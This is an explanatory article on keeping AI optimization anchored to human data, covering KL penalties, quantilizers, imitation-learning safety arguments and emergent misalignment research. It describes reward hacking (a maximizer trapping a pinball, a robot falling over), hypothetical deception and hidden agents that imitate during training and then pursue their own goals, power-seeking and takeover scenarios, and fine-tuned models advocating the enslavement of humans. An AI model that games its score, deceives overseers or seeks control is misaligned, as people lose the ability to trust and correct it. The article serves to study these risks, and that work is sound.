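# Can optimization anchored to human data reach superhuman outcomes safely?

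## What does it mean to anchor an optimizer to human data?

Anchored optimization methods aim to make an AI system score highly on some measure while keeping its outputs close to what people write, draw or do. Developers of chat assistants have long used one version. They train a model to predict human text, then adjust it toward answers that people rate highly, with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the original text predictor. The penalty guards against outputs that the measure overrates, which hard optimization tends to find because any measure of quality is approximate.

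The *base model* is the model after it has learned to predict human-generated data and before any optimization for a score. The data may be text, captioned images or records of people playing a game. The base model assigns every possible output a *base probability*, which approximates how often people produce such an output. Samples from the base model therefore roughly match what people produce, including the faults.

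To get something better than a typical sample, developers add a *scorer*, which gives each output a number for the optimizer to raise. The scorer can be a software test, a game result or a proof checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chat assistants, the scorer is a second neural network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two texts a person would prefer.

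*True value* is how good an output is by the standard people actually care about, and a scorer only approximates it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as the sum of true value and error, and trace the error in learned scorers to scarce data and human bias, among other causes. The human judgments are themselves noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two RLHF projects in which pairs of annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. The error may be small on a typical output, but an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring outputs, and an output can score high because of a large positive error instead of high true value.

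### The cat picture

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks compares two ways to make a picture of a cat. The first is to alter an image to maximize an image classifier's estimate of how likely it is that the image shows a cat. This produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that the classifier labels "cat" with great confidence. The second is to train an image model on captioned pictures and sample from it given the caption "cat", which produces a picture that looks like a cat.

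*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews experiments in which researchers start from a random image, then repeatedly compute how each pixel affects a classifier's output and change the image slightly to raise that output. With no constraint on the image, this produces fine-grained noise that people can't recognize but the classifier labels as, say, a bell pepper. With a weak constraint, such as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, it produces several pieces of pepper scattered across the picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that local features, like shiny green skin, are enough to tell peppers from other classes, and that adding patches of skin is easier than composing one whole pepper. When researchers instead searched only among images that a learned generator could produce, the pictures became far more realistic.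 The classifier was the same in all these cases, so the improvement came from the constraint.

Newer scorers have the same weakness. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several scorers in current use. With every scorer, they found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and bodies that blended into each other. They then tested the scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects. A popular scorer of human preference ranked the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, close to the 101 expected by chance, and the best existing scorer did so in 133.

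### Measuring distance from the base model

Staying close requires a measure of closeness, and the standard one is *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the base probability of an output $x$, and $\pi(x)$ for its probability under the optimized *policy*, meaning the system's rule for choosing outputs. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

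The KL divergence is an average over the outputs the new policy produces. Each output contributes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the original policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a base model, asked for a cat, draws an ordinary cat 99 times in 100 and a striking one once. A policy that draws each kind half the time has a divergence from the base model of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. A policy that always draws the striking cat has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Divergence rises a lot when a policy often does what the base model rarely does, but fairly little when it gives up things the base model often does. For example, a policy that drops half of the base model's outputs and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

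Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can also stay within a KL limit while doing something very strange, if it does so rarely. Kwa and colleagues calculate the KL divergence for a policy that copies the language model Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and otherwise emits one string with a log-probability of about −1,340 under that model. Always emitting the string would give a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats, but emitting it 1% of the time gives only 13.35 nats.

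### Penalty, top fraction, condition

The most widely used anchor is a KL penalty. The developer picks a coefficient β and trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(x)$ is the score. β sets the price of a nat in units of score. If β is zero, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and it would do so even if the scorer were perfect. For any β above zero the best policy is

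$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The left-hand term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence on the right reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

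An output's weight is proportional to its base probability, and each additional β of score multiplies that weight by e, about 2.72. An output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, however high its score.

Real training only approaches that ideal endpoint. In practice, the explicit penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), it often changes little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen level, which also anchors the optimizer to human data.

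A second method ranks the base model's outputs by score and samples at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named such a system a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and reports her bound on its expected cost relative to the base model's. At q = 1 it is the base model, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a pure maximizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses a low-compute approximation, which is to draw many samples and keep the best one (about a hundred draws for q = 0.01). Every output in the top fraction is exactly 1/q times likelier than under the base model, so a quantilizer obeys a *density-ratio cap*, a limit on how much likelier any single output may become. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/q).

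*Conditioning* means sampling from the base model given that the output has a stated property. For example, an image model can generate pictures given the caption "cat". For actions, Marks describes the decision transformer, a sequence model that learns from records of people playing, for instance, the Atari game Breakout, including their scores. It imitates typical play by default, but when conditioned on a high score, it imitates the play of someone who gets a high score. A "high score" can mean either a fixed target or a place in the top few percent of past scores, and the second definition makes the agent a quantilizer.

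Training with a KL penalty is also a kind of conditioning. Korbak and colleagues derive the exponential formula from Bayes' rule. To make their argument concrete, we can shift the scores so that the highest possible one is zero, which changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$, and imagine a judge who accepts each sample from the base model with probability $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The judge always accepts a top-scoring output and accepts others less often as their scores fall. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given that the judge accepted it is its base probability times its acceptance probability, divided by the overall acceptance rate. This is $\pi^*$, and $Z$ is the acceptance rate. Training with a KL penalty therefore aims at the same distribution we would get by sampling from the base model and letting the judge reject most of the samples. Marks's appendix describes how to sample from this distribution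 with a decision transformer, by drawing a target score, with high scores favoured exponentially over their usual frequency, and then sampling a game given that score.

The methods still treat extreme scores very differently. Suppose the base model draws an ordinary cat 99% of the time, a striking cat just under 1% of the time, and a jumble of whiskers and fur once in a million. The scorer gives these 0, 1 and 2 points respectively, wrongly ranking the jumble highest even though nobody wants it.

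| Policy | Ordinary cat | Striking cat | Jumble | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 39.7% | 59.5% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.142 | 7.2% | 83.3% | 9.5% | 4.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 31.2% | 68.7% | 10.3 |
| Top 1% | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 4.6 |
| No anchor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 13.8 |

With a moderate penalty of β = 0.2, the policy draws mostly striking cats and hardly ever the jumble, but when β is halved to 0.1, the penalty fails. At an equal divergence of 4.6 nats, the penalized policy produces the jumble about one time in ten and the quantilizer one time in ten thousand. This is because the exponential weight keeps rising with the score, while the quantilizer gives everything in its top fraction the same weight. Marks is wary of exponential weighting for this reason. The quantilizer is safer at this setting, but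 with q at one in a million it would draw only jumbles.

Conditioning on the caption differs from every row of the table. People wrote the captions, so the scorer's mistake about the jumble has no effect, but conditioning on a high score would reintroduce it.

### How far is superhuman?

People use "superhuman" in at least three senses here, and an anchor that permits one may rule out another.

The weakest sense of "superhuman" is *better than the typical contributor to the data*. Any of these methods can achieve this with a decent scorer, since the upper end of human work is already better than the middle. Marks expects agents conditioned on high scores to perform near the top of the human range but not much beyond it.

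A stronger sense is *better than the best contributor*. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes outperformed every player in its dataset. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which favours the model's most likely moves, can have this effect. Roughly, players make different mistakes, so the most likely move works like a majority vote. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect "skill denoising" and distinguish it from selecting among skills and from generalizing beyond them, all of which can happen without a scorer.

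In the strongest sense, a *superhuman outcome* is better than anything a person or group has achieved at the task. The term has this meaning here unless qualified. A chess model that beats everyone in its dataset can still fall short of this standard, because it may lose to a grandmaster who was not in the dataset. A treatment for a disease that no one can treat would qualify, but a base model would have no record of such a treatment to learn from.

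Experiments on image generators give early evidence of how an anchor affects performance. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that removing the KL constraint lowered image quality on two tasks and collapsed the variety of images on a third, while a well-tuned penalty preserved quality with similar task gains. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a small penalty even raised the final result on the main benchmark, because it reduced early exploitation of the secondary scorers. *GARDO* (2025), however, reports that pulling toward the reference model slows learning and discourages the search for new, high-scoring kinds of image, because the reference is usually worse than the policy one hopes to end up with. None of these tasks requires an image beyond what a person could make, so a penalty that does little harm here might severely limit performance on a task that does.

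*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's setting to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Moving further from human data may improve performance because the most valuable results may be ones that people rarely or never produce. It may also make the system less safe, because the scorer's worst errors can lie in the same direction, where human experience gives little reason to expect an output to be harmless.

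## Why would staying close to human data make optimization safer?

A 2022 dispute about pictures of faces raised many of the reasons for and against relying on human data for safety. It began when Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) questioned an older argument that human value is "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had argued that if a description of what people want leaves out one component, a powerful optimizer may create a future very far from what they want. If the description left out boredom, for example, the optimizer might repeat a single perfect moment again and again.

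Grace replied that we learn little about small errors by removing a component entirely, and she expects small errors from a system that learns from a lot of examples. A face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but image models that learn from photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She cited thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of computer-generated faces where nearly every face looks normal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Grace thinks that people drew their conclusion when the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and didn't revise it once deep learning could learn such things from data.

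Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that the test should be whether the *maximally* facelike image looks human. An AI system that uses a learned model of human values to choose its actions will look for whatever the model rates highest. The model then has to be right about extreme cases as well as typical ones, and a website full of typical faces is little evidence that a model gets the extremes right.

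Grace's defenders objected that face generators sample from the range of faces they have learned rather than search for the most facelike image. A larger generator with more training pictures produces more realistic faces. One defender set all the random inputs of a face generator to zero, the most likely setting, and got an ordinary face. A critic answered that likelihood was irrelevant, since the most likely essay under a model of human essays is a single word, or one word repeated if we correct for length. Someone who wants a really good essay needs a reliable judge of essays. The defenders agreed that a judge was necessary but pointed out that a judge alone can't produce essays. They thought the way to get a good one was to sample from the essays people write, conditional on the essay being good.

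The website's software is a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates faces and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from photographs. Samples from the generator look normal. Commenters predicted, without trying it, that the image the discriminator rates highest would look horrifying. This is plausible, because the unconstrained searches that Nguyen and colleagues review produced noise. Soares was therefore right to worry about maximizing a learned score, but sampling avoids this particular failure, as Grace's defenders argued. The two sides still disagreed about whether sampling is enough for an AI system that has to make good plans.

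### From faces to plans

One of Grace's defenders argued that it could be, and suggested diffusion planners as the template. An image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can turn pure noise into a picture. A second network can steer the process by scoring how well the picture fits a caption. A diffusion planner does the same with *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions, and its second network scores how well a trajectory meets a target. This is conditioning applied to plans, because the planner samples plans that are realistic according to its model, given that they reach the target.

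Turning up the steering on an image generator too far produces grotesque pictures. Turning it up on a planner produces plans that score higher but are less realistic, and the defender argued that an unrealistic plan would fail when someone tried it. He thought the dangerous failure was a realistic plan that would work but have a terrible result, which the scorer was too weak to detect. The equivalent for an image generator is a lifelike picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy child. His remedy was to keep improving the scorer along with the planner. He was optimistic because neural networks could recognize images very well long before they could generate realistic ones, so judging plans may also be easier than making them.

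Critics replied that steering toward a score is still optimization, and that staying close to the training data restrains it only by trading quality for typicality. This trade loses little quality with faces, because the training data are full of them. One critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get from a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered toward faces with a classifier. The best plans may be missing from human data in the same way. The critic also doubted that a better scorer would be enough, because people are easy to fool about whether an outcome is good, and an AI system with a hard task may find it easier to build something that looks like success than to succeed.

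The claim that unrealistic plans are harmless seems too strong. Somebody still carries out the first steps of such a plan, and trying to run a chemical plant at an impossible yield could destroy it. But the comparison with the corpse is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. Staying close to human data makes a system unlikely to choose plans that no person would consider, including strange ones that exploit the scorer's worst errors, but it does much less to prevent harmful plans that people do consider. The safety benefit therefore depends on how rare harmful behaviour is in the data and how much more common the search for a high score can make it.

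### What the data contain that the score leaves out

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks gives three reasons to expect an agent that imitates high-scoring people to be safer than one that learns by trial and error.

Marks's main reason is that human behaviour reflects values that nobody wrote into the score. Suppose a household robot is scored only on how quickly it tidies rooms. The people who demonstrate the task know we don't want vases broken, so they never knock one over. A model that learns from them is unlikely to knock over vases either, whatever the score, because that would be very unusual in its training data. He applies the same reasoning to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designer didn't intend. If the people in the data didn't cheat, cheating has a low base probability. This is also an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about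 forgotten components, since the data can cover vases even if the designer forgets them.

Imitation also makes new behaviour of any kind less likely. The agent will miss some good ideas, but it is also less likely to deceive people or resist being turned off. Marks argues that some of this protection may remain even if the agent keeps learning from its own attempts. If it stumbles on a deceptive strategy that scores very well, the strategy would still be unusual for the model, and deception may take many more rounds of training to become normal. Deception would appear hesitantly at first, so people would have time to notice it and give negative feedback.

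The third reason is that an imitator learns from recordings, without acting, so it already has some competence when it first acts. An agent that learns by trial and error may break vases before it has learned that its movements break them.

Marks describes these arguments as sketches and says he isn't very confident in all of them. They apply only to tasks where people can demonstrate a safe way of working, even an incompetent one. He thinks this probably holds for tending a kitchen or running a company, but is less sure about managing a smart power grid. The argument that bad behaviour spreads slowly also assumes that bad behaviour differs a lot from good behaviour. Marks points out that deception might require only a small change in the model's probabilities, in which case it could appear suddenly.

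A model can also match human behaviour on its training data and depart from it elsewhere. Marks imagines a model that approximates people by planning three actions ahead with a human-like understanding of the world. Planning four actions ahead instead might change its behaviour in a way people find unintuitive, though he doubts the result would look very strange. He cites as weak evidence that the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures when given gibberish. He also accepts that a model trained by imitation could acquire a goal of its own and behave well to hide it.

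Marks proposes experiments in small simulated worlds that could settle part of this. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can cheat by putting a bucket on its head. Researchers would train the agent on honest demonstrations, let it keep learning from its own attempts, and record how soon the bucket trick appears and how quickly it takes over.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Marks gives reasons to expect that harmful behaviour will be rare in the base model. Taylor proves a limit on how much optimizing with a quantilizer can increase it.

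Recall that a quantilizer makes the outputs in its top fraction q exactly 1/q times likelier. An output that straddles the cutoff rises by at most that factor, and everything below it drops to zero. Now let $c(x)$ be the harm that output $x$ does beyond anything the score records, and assume that it is never negative. Writing $\pi_q$ for the quantilizer and $\pi_0$ for the base model, we have

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_x \pi_q(x)\,c(x)$$

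$$\le\sum_x \frac{\pi_0(x)}{q}\,c(x)$$

$$=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the base model's, or 100 times for q = 0.01.

The abstract of Taylor's paper describes a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a million of the trades people make would cause a crash costing $1 billion, and that the other trades do no hidden harm. A base model that imitates traders has an expected harm of $1,000 per trade. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades, so its expected harm is at most $100,000 per trade. If the scorer mistakenly ranks the disastrous trade highest, a maximizer makes that trade every time.

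The proof holds even if we don't know which trades are dangerous or what mistakes the scorer makes. Expected harm would stay within the limit even if an enemy had designed the scorer. This is an advantage over repairing the scorer, which requires us to find its errors first.

The guarantee also covers some indirect routes to harm. MIRI argues that building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, because it is an action with a base probability, and a quantilizer will rarely take it if people very rarely do. This is a reply to a common objection to AI systems that settle for "good enough", which is that they could reach their target by building a maximizer. Similarly, a quantilizer asked to reduce cancer will rarely do so by making people die of another disease first, if people very rarely do that.

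Taylor also proved that no other policy has a better guarantee of this kind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result for a designer who knows only that the base model's expected hidden harm is at most some number k. If a policy raises one output's probability by a factor of t, and no other output's by more, the designer can't rule out that all the hidden harm comes from that output. The base model's expected harm could then still be k, but the policy's would be t times k, so the designer can't guarantee a lower limit for any policy with this largest factor. Among such policies, the one with the highest expected score raises the probabilities of the best-scoring outputs by the full factor t until they add up to one, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

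If a policy produces an output that the base model never would, its expected harm has no limit, because the base model's record contains no information about that output. Carey uses this to criticize methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and closeness to human behaviour. When actions vary continuously, like the force on a robot's joint, the base model gives each exact action a probability of zero, so a method that always picks one action has no guaranteed limit on harm. A policy that samples its outputs under a KL penalty avoids this particular problem.

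### What the proof assumes

The assumption that hidden harm is never negative rules out hidden benefits, which are common in human behaviour. For example, a nurse's unhurried conversation may calm a patient in a way that no score records. Suppose half of the plans in the data have a hidden benefit of 10 and half have a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden harm is zero, so the simple formula would give a bound of zero harm at any q. But if the scorer rates the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful plans, with an average harm of 10.

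Carey extends the guarantee to this case. If no output has a hidden benefit greater than b, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most

$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

which gives exactly 10 in the example. With q = 0.01, each unit of possible hidden benefit adds 99 units to the limit. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing outright, and a quantilizer between them does worse.

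Human data contain values that the score omits, but choosing the highest-scoring part of the data can remove some of them, which complicates Marks's argument about vases. For example, if careful nurses are slower and the score rewards speed, the top 1% of recorded shifts may contain very little conversation.

The guarantee also relies on the base model being safe. If one human trade in a thousand caused a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a crash in one trade in ten without violating the theorem.

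Finally, the guarantee covers only one decision. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the factors multiply. An agent that makes ten choices in a row, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times likelier than under the base model. We can avoid this by ranking whole plans and choosing once, which keeps the factor at 10, but we then need a base model whose plans are safe from beginning to end.

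### Tests on three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score given to the agent differed from the performance the designer wanted. People recorded 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball as demonstrations. Carey built each quantilizer by training a network to imitate the top-scoring fraction of these recordings. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

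| Task | Score given to the agent | Performance wanted | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (a simulated walking robot) | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
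| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The maximizer exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed it every time. This supports the claim that anchoring protects against a bad score. The evidence that quantilizers improve on plain imitation is much weaker, since it comes from one task at one setting. The paper is also inconsistent about which settings it tested. Its methods section lists values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the successful quantilizer used 0.01.

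The theory did not predict where quantilizers would do best. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, because its hidden term is always a penalty. Yet quantilizers did worse than imitation there, and a smaller q didn't consistently raise even the game score. Carey notes that a real quantilizer only has samples from the base distribution and learns to imitate them imperfectly. Data could be very scarce at small q, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with about 38 attempts for Hopper.

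Hopper probably worked because its score predicted good play within the human range. In the recordings, attempts with more forward lean also tended to go better, so the top 1% were skilled attempts. Lean stopped predicting good play only when the maximizer leaned further than a robot can while walking, which the people playing had little reason to do.

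## Is human data itself a safe anchor?

Taylor's guarantee is only useful if the base model is fairly safe, and human data could make that model dangerous in several ways. People do harmful and reckless things. Some acts are safe when one person does them but unsafe when millions of copies of a model do. People have also written a lot about AI systems that turn against their makers, and a model may imitate them.

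### The same rule with a different base

Human data is still much safer than some alternatives. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines quantilizers that have no human data, only a base that gives every reachable outcome the same probability. In its running example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left into a ghost but can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose these three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 picks at random between the two highest-scoring outcomes. In two of the six possible orders, both are fruit, so Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, he survives half the time, so death is never more likely than survival.

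Under most scores, a quantilizer favours larger sets of outcomes. If the outcomes open to a surviving agent contain n copies of those open to a dead one, then at least n times as many rearrangements of the scores among the outcomes make the quantilizer favour survival as make it favour death. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for maximizers, for agents that accept anything above a threshold, and for agents that minimize the score. They expect capable AI systems to seek power because an agent that stays switched on and gains resources can reach more outcomes.

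A quantilizer's protection comes from its base distribution. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 possible outcomes require an AI system to take control from people first. A uniform base gives these outcomes a 99.9% probability, so Taylor's theorem gives no useful limit at any q. If only one human plan in a million involves taking control, a quantilizer that uses the same selection rule with a human base and q = 0.01 takes control with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

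The theorem counts possible scores, but doesn't measure how likely a designer is to choose a bad one. It also depends on choosing *outcomes* at random. A robot that moves its motors at random is unlikely to take control of anything. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two cases to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

### Harmful and reckless people

MIRI responded to the worry that a quantilizer might build a maximizer by saying that people rarely build one. A critic in the dispute about faces objected that a person might well try. AI companies now employ many people to build increasingly powerful optimizers, and the base probability also depends on the task. Few wedding plans involve training a powerful AI system, but some plans to cure a disease within five years might. If one in 200 of the plans for a cure does, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose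 such a plan half the time. A scorer that estimates each plan's chance of success might rank these plans near the top, because a powerful AI system would help with almost any hard problem.

One remedy is to choose carefully whom the model imitates. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model might instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person increases the risk, since a brilliant biologist could invent something very beneficial that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. A commenter on the post argued that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the risk added by selecting high-scoring outputs. In the theorem, however, the two count equally, so making the base model 1,000 times more harmful raises the limit as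 much as lowering q from 1 to 0.001.

Developers could also train only on people they have reason to trust. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says imitation learning has many of the safety benefits of its own proposal, which is to predict what people would write, because an imitator only tries to produce what safe humans would. But we have no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates.

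### One person and a million copies

Even a perfect imitation of a careful person may be unsafe if it acts much more often than people do. Suppose a thousand engineers run an electricity grid, each makes ten important decisions a day, and one decision in a billion causes a catastrophic blackout. We would expect a blackout about every 270 years. An AI system with the same error rate that made 100 million such decisions a day would cause one about every ten days. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore sets the standard that we should be able to sample from the base many times without ever getting a bad output.

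Copies can also interact. One investor who sells shares after bad news does little harm, but a million copies that sell in the same second could crash the market. Taylor's proof assumes that each output has a fixed harm, but the harm from each sale here depends on how many other copies sell. The guarantee can therefore fail even at q = 1, where the quantilizer only imitates humans. A crowd of people is safer in this respect because its members notice different things and react at different times.

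*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) addresses part of this problem by proving a limit on the probability of events over a whole sequence of actions. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and uses the probability left over to ask the demonstrator what to do. If its estimates add up to 95%, it asks 5% of the time. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the proof also limits its probability with the imitator acting. This covers mistakes that lead to further mistakes. The imitator also needs to ask less and less often. But a million copies would have to be compared with a million demonstrators acting at once and at machine speed, and nobody has data on how that would go.

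### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person, so an advanced imitator is unlikely to do this.

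Most of the paper answers arguments that an imitator could still go wrong. One argument is that a model might learn to do a task perfectly rather than as a person would, because "do this perfectly" is the simpler pattern. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human plans from perfect ones. Another argument is that a model that imitates people making plans must contain a planner, which may discover that taking control serves its goals. They reply that the planner only needs to plan as well as people do, and that nothing in the model carries out its plan, which is just an intermediate result.

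A third argument is that training could produce a hidden agent that imitates people until training ends and then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove this agent, because it does nothing useful during training except approve the output of the part that imitates people. They admit this reply isn't conclusive, since it depends on the model's architecture.

Their main argument seems strong for a model whose abilities and circumstances resemble a person's. It is weaker for a model with far more power, because people haven't taken over the world partly because they lacked the opportunity. We have no record of what someone would do if they suddenly could. This weakness matters less if AI systems gain power gradually and many of them hold each other in check, as people do.

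The argument also doesn't cover harms short of extinction or systems that optimize beyond imitation. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods are much more dangerous. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), they and their colleagues argue that a KL penalty can become unreliable when the anchor is a predictive model of a trusted person rather than the person.

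### Bad characters in human text

Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument from a story by Gwern Branwen. In the story, a model comes to believe that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues it in the usual way, by taking over the world. They reply that a model has little reason to believe this unless its prompt begins such a story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can write that a character takes over the world but doesn't know how to do it.

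This is a good reply to worries about AI taking over the world, but authors do know how to do lesser harm. Someone writing dialogue for a villainous AI could include a convincing fraudulent email or a command that deletes files. Developers also routinely tell chat assistants that they are AI systems, which may be enough to make them imitate some of what people have written about AI. Experiments since 2025 suggest that it can take surprisingly little to make a model act like a bad character.

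Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests and answers containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even advocated enslaving humans. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

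Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models without safety training showed the effect too.

They explain it by the characters, or *personas*, that a model learns from human text. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into simpler components and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. In a collection of web text, the component with the strongest effect on misalignment responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting this component made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models give fewer.

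A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few bad answers could change a model's behavior so much. Suppose the base model gives a 99.9% probability that the writer of an answer is a competent assistant and 0.1% that it is a malicious character. The assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, and the malicious character does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds that the writer is malicious by 50. The probability of the malicious character is about 71% after two insecure answers and over 99% after three. The model then predicts malicious answers on every other subject too. Fine-tuning isn't exactly Bayesian updating, and the experiments used thousands of examples, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

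This is a problem for anchored optimization because harmful outputs that are each very rare may all come from one character. A policy that always plays a character with a base probability of one in a thousand has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many harmful things the character does. An optimizer might move toward such a character if the scorer rewards something the character does more often than a good assistant does.

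Later work partly supports this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well-aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward, which suggests that the original model matters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. When given varied persona prompts, a model trained on insecure code showed less varied internal activity than the original model.

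### How easily does human text bring them out?

Emergent misalignment has limits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice in the training data was bad, but for code the bad share had to reach 75%. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

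Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether human text about bad characters is enough. They first fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers written by another AI model. A second AI model then judged the models' answers to eight open-ended questions, with 30 answers per question, and rated 17% to 35% of them misaligned. After training on good answers from the same fields, the rate was below 0.5%.

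They then found internal features that caused misalignment and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The text they found was about villains, domination and manipulation, and often came from blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. For three of the models, they turned the most relevant documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human content and tone. Models trained on these pairs gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent 32% of the time. But when the training pairs were new ones that an AI model wrote with the same documents as inspiration, misalignment reached almost 11% with little incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents had a weaker effect.

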